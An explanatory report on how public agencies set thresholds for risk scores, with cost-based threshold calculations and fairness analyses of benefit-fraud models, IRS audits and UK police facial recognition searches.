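| Harms counted | Total harm of a false positive | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| £50 of staff time to restore payments | £50 | 8% |
| Plus £150 in late fees and borrowing costs | £200 | 25% |
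| Plus £800 for distress | £1,000 | 63% |
| Plus a 1 in 50 chance of an eviction that does £100,000 of harm | £3,000 | 83% |
| Plus £1,200 for its effect on other eligible people | £4,200 | 88% |

An agency that counted only the costs to its own budget would stop paying the rent of people who were 90 per cent likely to be honest. Eviction is the largest item in the table, but it happens to only one in 50 people, so a survey of a few dozen claimants could easily miss it.

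Rasmusen (1995) lists three kinds of harm from false convictions: the suffering of those convicted, the fear of others who might be convicted, and the lawful activities that people give up as a result. For a benefit agency, the equivalents are the last three kinds of harm in the table, apart from direct expenses.

The harm from missed cases needs the same care, because it may be smaller than the amount overpaid. When the office overpays someone by £600, taxpayers lose £600 but the recipient gains it, and a poor family may have spent it on food. Kaplow counts offenders' gains in his calculations, though he accepts that this is controversial. Most voters would probably not count a fraudster's gain, and criminal gangs have a weaker claim to have their gains counted than a family that misread a form. An office could count the full £600 as harm for simplicity, so long as it realises that this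 gives a lower threshold than counting everybody's welfare would.

*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2012) suggests comparing an innocent person's risk of a false conviction with her risk of becoming a victim of crime, and regards this comparison as more important than Blackstone's ratio. The comparison works best for crimes such as burglary, where the same person faces both risks. With benefit fraud, the loss is spread over all taxpayers, while a false accusation falls on one claimant. Tribe noticed a related problem, that legislators listen most to people whose status protects them from false accusations. A fairer test is to ask what threshold someone would choose without knowing whether she would be a taxpayer, a minister or a claimant.

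Distress has no market price, but researchers can estimate it by asking people how much compensation they would need for it, or how many missed overpayments they would tolerate to prevent one wrongful suspension. Past compensation ranged from an average of about £63 for stopped child benefit in Britain to $300,000 for Robert Williams's arrest. These amounts are a poor guide by themselves because they reflect bargaining power and legal costs as well as suffering.

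Lost trust is easier to estimate from what people do. If every 100 wrongful suspensions led 20 other eligible people to give up £6,000 each, that would add £1,200 to the cost of each wrongful suspension, as shown in the table's last row. This loss would appear as a saving in the agency's accounts, so someone has to look for it.

Rough estimates are often good enough. If experts can agree only that wrongly stopping payments is between 3 and 10 times as harmful as a missed case, the threshold is between 75 and 91 per cent. A score of 40 per cent is therefore too low to justify stopping payments, even if the experts can't settle whether to value distress at £800 or £900.

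### A procedure for a regulator

A regulator could require an agency to set its thresholds in the following order, before it uses the scores on anyone.

1. List each action separately, with the mildest alternative that would still protect the public.
2. Price all four outcomes from the same starting point, including harm to claimants and others outside the agency. Publish a low and a high estimate, and let people who have been through a wrongful investigation challenge them.
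3. Turn the estimates into a range of thresholds. For severe actions, use the top of the range unless the agency can justify a lower figure.
4. Using recent cases, some of them chosen at random, find out how many people at each score are true cases. If no score reaches the threshold, forbid the action on the score alone.
5. Raise the threshold if staff can't handle the cases properly or if it breaks a cap on false positives. Never lower it to fill a quota.
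6. Repeat the check every year, and whenever the model, the rules or the base rate changes.

The table applies this to the 10,000 people from the calibration example, with thresholds of 17 per cent for sending a letter and 83 per cent for stopping payments.

| Score | People | Share who are true cases | Letter? | Stop payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 6,000 | 6% | No | No |
| 20% to 40% | 1,500 | 26% | Yes, if there are enough staff | No |
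| 40% to 60% | 900 | 40% | Yes | No |
| 60% to 80% | 600 | 50% | Yes | No |
| Over 80% | 1,000 | 60% | Yes | No |

If the office can handle only 2,500 letters, it should write to everyone who scores 40 per cent or more. That would reach 1,260 people with wrong claims and 1,240 honest people, for a net gain of 1,260 × £250 − 1,240 × £50 = £253,000. Writing to the next 1,500 people would add £42,000, which the government could compare with the cost of more staff. The office would not stop anyone's payments because of a score, even those of the 1,000 people whose scores average 90 per cent.

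## How have authorities set their thresholds in practice?

Authorities have often set thresholds based on how many leads they produce or how many cases staff can handle, and have said little publicly about the harm to innocent people. The best-documented dispute is over face searches of Britain's Police National Database, where police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

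### What the threshold does in a face search

Two settings control which custody photographs a search returns. One is the maximum number of photographs, and the other is the minimum similarity score. Without a minimum score, the software always returns somebody, even if police have never arrested the culprit and so have no custody photograph of them. With a high minimum, most of those searches return nothing, but the software can also exclude a culprit who is on file when the search picture is poor.

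A low threshold puts at risk the people whose photographs police hold, some of whom have never committed a crime. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Bot Mutiny reports that the police inspectorate found forces had kept custody images they should have deleted.

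### The laboratory's tests

The Home Office commissioned Britain's National Physical Laboratory to test the software that police use for these searches, and the laboratory reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers, from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, to search a database of about 180,000 real custody images. The database had equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, it also held a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person.

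With no threshold, the volunteer ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results when the laboratory applied a threshold.

| Threshold | Volunteer found | Stranger returned, all searches | White volunteers | Asian volunteers | Black volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
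| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The last four columns give the false positive rate per search, the share of searches for a volunteer not in the database that returned at least one other person. The chance that a particular person in the database comes under suspicion is far smaller.

The gaps were even wider for some groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9 per cent for black women and 0.4 per cent for black men. At 0.70, it was 71.6 per cent for black women and 8.4 per cent for white men. A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then found a larger share of Asian volunteers (98 per cent) than of white volunteers (91 per cent) or black volunteers (87 per cent).

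Strangers on the list usually belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore estimated who would be wrongly listed if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would be the subject of 69 per cent of searches but make up only 29 per cent of the strangers ranked first. Black women would be the subject of 1 per cent of searches but make up 9 per cent of those strangers.

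The rates in real searches may differ from these, because the volunteers' photographs were much better than most CCTV stills and the police database is about 100 times as large as the test one, so it contains many more potential lookalikes. White men make up most arrests, so most of the extra lookalikes are probably white men, and the real gaps between groups could be narrower or wider than in the test.

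### A higher threshold for one month

The first signs of bias came well before these results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office tested an updated version of the software in 2022 and found more false positives for women than men, and differences between racial groups. The policing minister, Jones (2026), said in a parliamentary answer, *Police*, that the Home Office received the laboratory's initial findings in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September.

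The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold. According to internal documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the change greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, and the council reversed the decision the following month after forces complained. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would produce 3,500 lists of possible matches instead of 14,000.

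Police forces said that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit". Their case depends on treating a match as a lead rather than as grounds for arrest. A missed match might leave a rapist unidentified, while a stranger on the list takes up only a few minutes if the operator rejects him. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

That last point is weak evidence, because police don't always log their searches and nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match. Pete Fussey, the former police adviser, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, elected police and crime commissioners, including Preston, Lowe and colleagues, also criticised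 the "concerning in-built bias".

### Did the higher threshold lose real suspects?

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent is in the share of searches that returned a list, whether or not the list included the culprit. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every stranger and lost only 8 in 100 correct matches. If real searches had behaved the same way, most of the lists that police lost would have contained only strangers. But real searches probably lost more of the correct matches than the test did, because a blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score.

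Scotland's rate of about 2 useful results per 100 searches gives a rough idea of the possible loss. In England and Wales, 1,000 searches would have produced 560 lists before the change, and about 20 of them would have been useful if Scotland's rate applied there. The higher threshold would have removed 420 lists. Even if those included all 20 useful ones, about 400 would have led nowhere. This calculation can't show whether the change lost one identification, which might not be serious, or all 20, which would be.

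Police could have taken past searches that led to a confirmed identification and counted how many of the correct photographs scored below the new threshold. Wilding and Boffey mention no such count in their account of the decision. The council could also have kept the higher threshold for routine crimes and allowed a lower one for murder or rape, while requiring officers to have independent evidence before approaching anyone matched at the lower threshold.

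The Home Office doesn't issue guidance on the threshold. According to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets it for all forces, to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold is.

The published tests help narrow down the setting police use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's table, a rate that high is possible only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups are large. Searches have also become more likely to return someone. The inspectorate's figure for the year to March 2026, as reported by CaraComp, is 74 per cent. The figure was 56 per cent before the threshold went up, although the two figures may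 not count results in the same way.

### The replacement software

Better software can reduce the trade-off between finding culprits and sparing strangers. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of the planned replacement on the same volunteers. The replacement uses a different scoring scale, on which every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no stranger scored above 3,051. At any threshold between those scores, the software found every volunteer and returned no strangers, so its accuracy did not differ between groups.

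Outside that range, some differences reappeared. At a threshold low enough to return strangers in 5 per cent of searches, the false-positive rate was 2.8 per cent for volunteers over 41 and 8.2 per cent for those in their twenties. At a threshold high enough to miss 10 per cent of all volunteers, the replacement software missed 18 per cent of black women. But racial gaps in false positives were much smaller than with the current software. When the replacement returned strangers in 2 per cent of all searches, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent for white volunteers and 2.4 per cent for black volunteers.

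The Home Office describes the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", but the test can't support a claim that strong. The volunteers included only 60 black women. If each woman counts as one independent trial, a result with no errors can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 5 per cent for black women. The test also used good photographs and a small database, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may close in real searches.

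In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the replacement in police work early in 2026, but it now says forces can begin to adopt it in 2027. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that the current supplier's newer versions make fewer errors. Police may therefore not have needed to wait for a new supplier to reduce the bias.

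The police will still choose the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the replacement's test says the department will base its recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence, but police can consider changing them "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could therefore ask for a lower setting again.

### Live cameras

Police have been more open about live facial recognition. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. The forces already knew that the algorithm performed well in American tests and wanted to know how it performed in police conditions, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*.

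At the time, the Metropolitan Police used the software's default threshold of 0.6. Computer Weekly reports that at this setting the software would wrongly match 1 in 6,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people, or 1 in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. The software found black women on the watchlist somewhat less often than others, but ID Tech Wire reports that the difference was not statistically significant. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false matches increased, and significantly more of them were of black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

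Forces have since published settings such as 0.64, which should produce fewer false alerts than 0.6 with the same software and watchlist. These settings are on a different scale from the 0.80 used in the national database tests.

A published threshold is also of limited use without the size of the watchlist. A police force that expanded its list from 1,000 to 10,000 people would get about ten times as many false alerts at the same threshold. At the rate of 1 in 6,000, scanning three million faces would produce 500 false alerts, but the Metropolitan Police recorded 10 from just over three million faces in 2024–25. Stricter settings, smaller watchlists and newer software could all have contributed to the difference.

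Live cameras generally justify more caution than a database search, because officers may stop a person within seconds of the alert. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the cameras misidentified in London, says police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. A missed match on the street may also matter less, because police can look for a wanted person in other ways. In a database search, a CCTV image may be their only lead.

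In February 2026 Jones told Parliament that the Home Office had set no limit on the proportion of live facial recognition results that may be wrong. Individual forces have to decide when a problem is serious enough to stop using the technology. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the force paused its cameras after academics found that they were significantly more likely to identify black people than people of other ethnic groups. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, reports that the laboratory has since assessed another live system, Corsight Apollo 4, for fairness at three thresholds.

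### Investigating as many people as staff can handle

Benefit and tax agencies often set no minimum probability and instead select the highest-scoring cases, up to the number their investigators can handle. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) chose housing-benefit claims to review this way, and Rotterdam chose welfare recipients to investigate. Rotterdam typically investigated between 1,000 and 1,500 people, so whether it investigated the person ranked 1,200th depended on how many staff it had.

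A fixed quota can also lead an agency to investigate more innocent people after it succeeds in preventing fraud. If the agency always investigates 500 people and fraud falls by half, more of those 500 will be honest, unless it lets its investigators stop early.

### Working out the cost ratio from a threshold

An authority that doesn't say how it weighs the two errors still reveals something by acting. If it acts on people with a probability *p* of being true cases, and believes this does more good than harm, then

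C_FP ÷ C_FN ≤ *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At a marginal hit rate of 20 per cent, four in five of the people who only just reach the threshold are innocent, so the agency must consider a false positive at most 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, times as bad as a missed case. That ratio is exactly 0.25 if the agency would stop at 20 per cent even with unlimited staff, but it could be lower if the agency stops there because it has run out of investigators.

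Agencies usually publish only the average hit rate. If the score ranks people correctly, this average is higher than the marginal rate, so using it in the formula gives too high a limit. The table applies the formula to the average hit rates for two scoring systems and for the British child benefit suspensions, which did not involve a score.

| Action | Average share of true cases | Highest possible cost ratio |
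|---|---|---|
| Housing-benefit review, 2021–22 | 28% overpaid | 0.39 |
| Rotterdam welfare investigation | about 32% | 0.47 |
| Immediate suspension of child benefit, 2025 | 38% | 0.61 |

The figure for housing benefit seems reasonable if a review means spending an evening finding documents, but not if the council stops paying a claimant's rent because she misses the letter. Rotterdam's figure is harder to defend. If the last people it selected were no more likely than average to have broken a rule, about 21 per cent of them had, and the ratio falls to 0.27. To justify that ratio, the city would have to believe that investigating four honest people, some of them in their homes, was no worse than missing one violation, which might be an unreported change that entitled somebody to more money.

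An implied ratio describes an authority's values only if the authority knew its hit rate. The tax authority did not knowingly choose the child benefit ratio of 0.61. In its pilot, 61 per cent of the people it suspended were ineligible, so it may have expected a similar result and accepted a ratio of up to about 1.6.

The laboratory's face-search results cover several thresholds, so they allow a more detailed calculation. Suppose police run 2,000 searches and the culprit is in the database in half of them. The table shows what each reduction in the threshold adds.

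| Change in threshold | Extra correct matches | Extra searches that return only strangers | Strangers-only searches per extra match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 | 21 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 | 65 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 is worthwhile only if missing a culprit is at least 21 times as bad as returning a list of strangers. That could be true for a serious crime if operators reliably reject strangers. But if each list contains one stranger and operators wrongly accept one stranger in 20, the 104 extra lists would produce about five wrong suspects, as many as the extra culprits found. If only one search in ten were for somebody in the database, the lower threshold would return about 190 extra lists of strangers for each extra culprit.

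With poor CCTV pictures, a lower threshold would probably find more culprits than the table shows, but with 19 million photographs to search, it would also return more strangers. Police could redo the calculation for real cases using the search results they hold.

### Does publishing a threshold help offenders?

The public can find a reason for the threshold on live cameras. In the 2023 tests, false matches fell significantly more often on black people when the threshold was below 0.6. For the national database, police have published tests, but not the threshold they use or the evidence for it. DWP told councils how many claims it selected, which makes the role of its budget clear but doesn't explain why a claimant's risk was high enough to justify a review. The US tax authority keeps its selection criteria secret.

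The risk that offenders could use a threshold to avoid detection is a weak reason for an authority to keep it secret for face searches. A burglar can cover his face whatever the threshold is, and he can't calculate what score a CCTV still of him will get. Police forces have published their settings for live facial recognition cameras and continue to make arrests with them.

The argument against publishing is stronger for fraud, but it applies mainly to what goes into the score. Knowing that the agency acts at 0.15 doesn't help a claimant who doesn't know how the model would score her claim. If she also knew which entries raised the score, she could change them. A gang that files thousands of claims could learn a good deal by seeing which ones the agency stops, even without a published threshold. By contrast, if an office uses a fixed rule and checks every claim above £10,000, publishing the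 limit lets people avoid the check by claiming £9,999.

When the cut-off depends on staffing, last year's cut-off would be little help to anyone planning a fraud this year. The agency could also publish the marginal hit rate and the costs it considered without revealing the score. Claimants could then challenge its decision that finding one true case justifies investigating four honest people.

Published results leave some room for doubt when the authority leaves out the evidence behind them. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the Metropolitan Police announced that its Croydon trial had produced a single false alert, but did not release the full evaluation. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said in response to the database tests that meaningful oversight requires "the timely publication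 of relevant research".

Even if an authority were justified in keeping its threshold and test results from the public, it could give them to a regulator in confidence. The government's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards, and this body would be well placed to check the threshold and results. In the database dispute, the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not get that chance. According to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the first findings reached the Home Office, despite regular contact with the department and the police.

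## Do the errors fall equally, and should thresholds differ between groups?

An agency can apply the same threshold to everyone and still flag innocent people in one group twice as often as in another. Suppose it screens 10,000 people in each of two groups, and wrong claims are twice as common in Group A as in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
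| Wrong claims flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Correct claims flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The model is about twice as likely to flag an honest person in Group A as an honest person in Group B, although two other measures are equal between the groups. Half its flags are correct in each group, and it misses the same share of wrong claims in each.

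The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the formula behind this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). With *b* for the base rate, it is

false positive rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

At a precision of 50 per cent the middle term is 1, so the false positive rate is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 × 0.6, or 6.7 per cent, for Group A and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 × 0.6, or 3.2 per cent, for Group B. If two groups have equal precision and miss rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right. In Chouldechova's data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With those base rates, any tool with equal precision and miss rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black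 defendants as for white ones.

The agency could raise the threshold for Group A until its false positive rate was also 3.2 per cent. It would then flag about 284 correct claims there instead of 600. If it caught only 450 wrong claims instead of 600, precision in Group A would rise to 61 per cent and the miss rate to 55 per cent. Both would now differ from Group B's.

Group A's recorded base rate may be wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of claims in each group are wrong, but investigators are quicker to suspect people in Group A and wrongly record a violation in 1 of every 20 correct claims there. The records would put Group A's base rate at 9.75 per cent. Some flags counted as right would then repeat the investigators' mistakes. Unequal checking can have a similar effect. If investigators check Group A twice as often as Group B and analysts treat unchecked claims as correct, Group A will seem to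 have twice the violation rate. Random checks would fix the unequal checking but not the investigators' bias.

A gap in false positive rates is a good reason to investigate a model, but closing the gap is a poor goal by itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that an authority can sometimes lower a group's rate by making worse predictions about its members, so that it acts against unlucky people instead of the riskiest ones. It can also lower the rate by screening more innocent people. If our agency added 9,000 honest, low-risk claimants to Group A and flagged none of them, the group's false positive rate would halve to 3.3 per cent, but the same 600 honest people would still get letters.

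### Black taxpayers and American tax audits

The IRS does not collect data on race (*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, 2023), so it can't count its audits by race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used first names, surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

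The range comes from two ways of using those probabilities. One method counts a person with a 50 per cent probability as half a Black taxpayer and half a non-Black one. If two such people live on the same street and the IRS audits only the one who is Black, this method splits the audit equally between the groups, so it tends to understate the gap. The other method fits a straight line to the audit rates at different probabilities and takes its values at 0 and 100 per cent as the rates for non-Black and Black taxpayers. It tends to overstate the gap if the IRS also audits non-Black people more often when they live in mostly Black neighbourhoods.

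The IRS did not use race to choose whom to audit. An important cause of the gap in audit rates was how it chose among people claiming the EITC, the tax credit for low-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues used the results of random audits to simulate other ways of choosing. Choosing the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led the IRS to audit Black taxpayers at higher rates, but trying to avoid audits that find nothing, or looking only for wrongly claimed credits, tended to increase their audit rate.

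Even two perfectly accurate models can send auditors to different people if they predict different things. Suppose one tax return has an 80 per cent chance of a $1,000 mistake in a credit, and another has a 40 per cent chance of understating the tax on business income by $10,000. A model that predicts the chance of any error ranks the first return higher. A model that predicts the amount ranks the second higher, because its expected error is $4,000, compared with $800 for the first.

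Cost also affects which returns an office audits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that postal audits of the EITC are relatively cheap. An office that counts successful cases per hour of work will therefore favour auditing small credits over business income, even where the business has underpaid by more.

In 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's own early research supported the finding. The agency then changed how it selects EITC returns and said it would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and several other credits. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the overall gap, since much of it comes from those audits. Whether the IRS still selects Black claimants disproportionately for the remaining audits depends on the new selection method, not the number of audits.

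### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to deal with bias before using a model on anyone. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, which would replace the caseworker who first reviews welfare applications and decides which need investigating. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out nationality and postcodes, as well as age and gender, which Rotterdam's model had used.

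Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
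| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict because the base rates differ. The figures imply that investigators judged 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others to need investigating. The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective, so some of the difference may come from how investigators judged the applications rather than from the applications themselves.

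Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that the city should spread this burden evenly. They thought the last row focused too narrowly on efficiency. Their choice seems sensible when an investigation can include bank statements and home visits, although it allows flags to be correct more often for some groups than for others.

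The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. To reduce this gap, the analysts reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to faulty applications from people with Western nationalities and sound applications from people with non-Western nationalities, and less to the rest. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. The city then tried the model on real applications for a few months in 2023.

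| Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged? | First model, past applications | Reweighted model, past applications | Reweighted model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Men or women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting also had side effects before the pilot. It widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and the gap between full-time parents and other people in false positive rates.

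Nobody has established why the bias changed direction in the pilot. The applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or a few months may have produced too few cases to measure the gaps reliably. On its openresearch.amsterdam project page, the city says that the bias analysis was inconclusive, and that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse, however, found that investigations increased during the pilot and that the share uncovering a problem hardly improved. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published the underlying counts, though it warns that the city could not reproduce all of its own results.

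The pilot's threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases needed investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice, so the scores were likely too high. A higher threshold would have reduced needless investigations, but it might not have removed the gaps between groups.

Amsterdam dropped the model in November 2023. In March 2022, its council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked it to stop, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. Leaving the work to caseworkers also meant some bias, since the city had tested their decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center, more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

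### Advances of Universal Credit in Britain

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first regular payment. DWP uses a machine-learning model to score these requests and refers the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses the advance. The employee doesn't see the score, and DWP mixes in some low-risk requests at random.

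DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups using data from April 2024 to March 2025. It counts a referral as correct if the employee refused the advance. A figure of 2 in the table means twice the comparison group's rate.

| Group | Compared with | Rate of referral | Share of referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
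| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model referred people aged 45 and over more often, and its referrals of them were less often correct. (Trendall's later article for Civil Service World gives this age as 35, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group.) The scores may exaggerate older people's risk, or they may be accurate but bunched just above the threshold for older people, where more referrals are wrong. DWP could show which explanation is right by publishing the marginal hit rate for each age group. The figure of 49 for people aged 66 and over deserves less attention, because they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data and qualify only in unusual circumstances.

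The result for non-UK nationals is different and matches Chouldechova's formula. Employees refused about the same share of referred requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals, so a referral was equally good evidence in both groups. But the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so it also wrongly referred them about 2.3 times as often. DWP can fairly say that the flags are equally reliable, but a non-UK national with an honest request is still more likely to face a check.

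DWP describes the result for couples as consistent, because the model referred them less often and was also right about them less often. This test checks only whether both figures fall on the same side of 1, not how far apart they are. A referral of a couple was only a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person. If more than about 21 per cent of referrals of single people were correct, honest couples were more likely to be wrongly referred than single people were, despite the lower referral rate.

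These comparisons depend on employees refusing the right requests. If foreign claimants found it harder to produce the documents that employees wanted, some of the refusals counted as correct would be mistakes. A wrong referral typically delays the money by one day if the employee approves the advance, whereas a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for weeks.

DWP could not test for differences by race, sex or disability, because fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model referred had answered DWP's optional questions about these characteristics. Amnesty International objected that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010, which is misleading because the Act defines race to include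 nationality.

The IMA, the watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into the model and took no further action. It reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP showed it, in confidence, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This rules out the most direct kind of bias, but the 2.27 figure still needs explaining. Amsterdam's first model didn't use nationality either, and it still flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often.

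### Small savings and a new test

The case for accepting these gaps depends partly on what the model achieves. DWP says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. In a letter to MPs, the department's most senior official said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is at most about £1.7 million a year, compared with the £800 million DWP paid out in advances in 2024–25. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost, and DWP did not say.

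Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud. DWP's estimate of annual advances fraud fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap, and DWP has no programme of random checks on advances that would give a firmer figure. The model may deter some fraudsters from applying, but nobody has measured this.

DWP concluded in July 2025 that there was minimal concern about discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis. A year later, DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, according to the committee's listing of the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

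DWP is meanwhile testing a related model on a larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model helps choose which claims to review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. The National Audit Office found that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, below the 24 per cent DWP had expected. A model that chose better could therefore spare many people whose claims are correct a review.

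A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were for each protected group. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. The reply may be accurate, since a review or a check on an advance is not formally a fraud investigation, but the people checked would have learned more from the rates. DWP should publish these rates for the new model before it leaves the test stage.

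### One threshold for everyone

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* favours treating people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates of risk available. This follows from the cost-based threshold. If a needless letter does the same harm to whoever receives it and every missed overpayment costs the same, the office should write to anyone whose claim has at least a 17 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever their group.

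The main moral objection is that honest people in Group A bear more suspicion because of what other people in the group have done. Supporters can reply that every prediction has this effect on somebody. Our shift worker, for example, also comes under suspicion because other people with irregular pay made wrong claims. The reply is reasonable when an agency sends a letter asking for payslips, but it is much weaker when the agency stops payments or searches homes, or when the group's high base rate comes from biased records.

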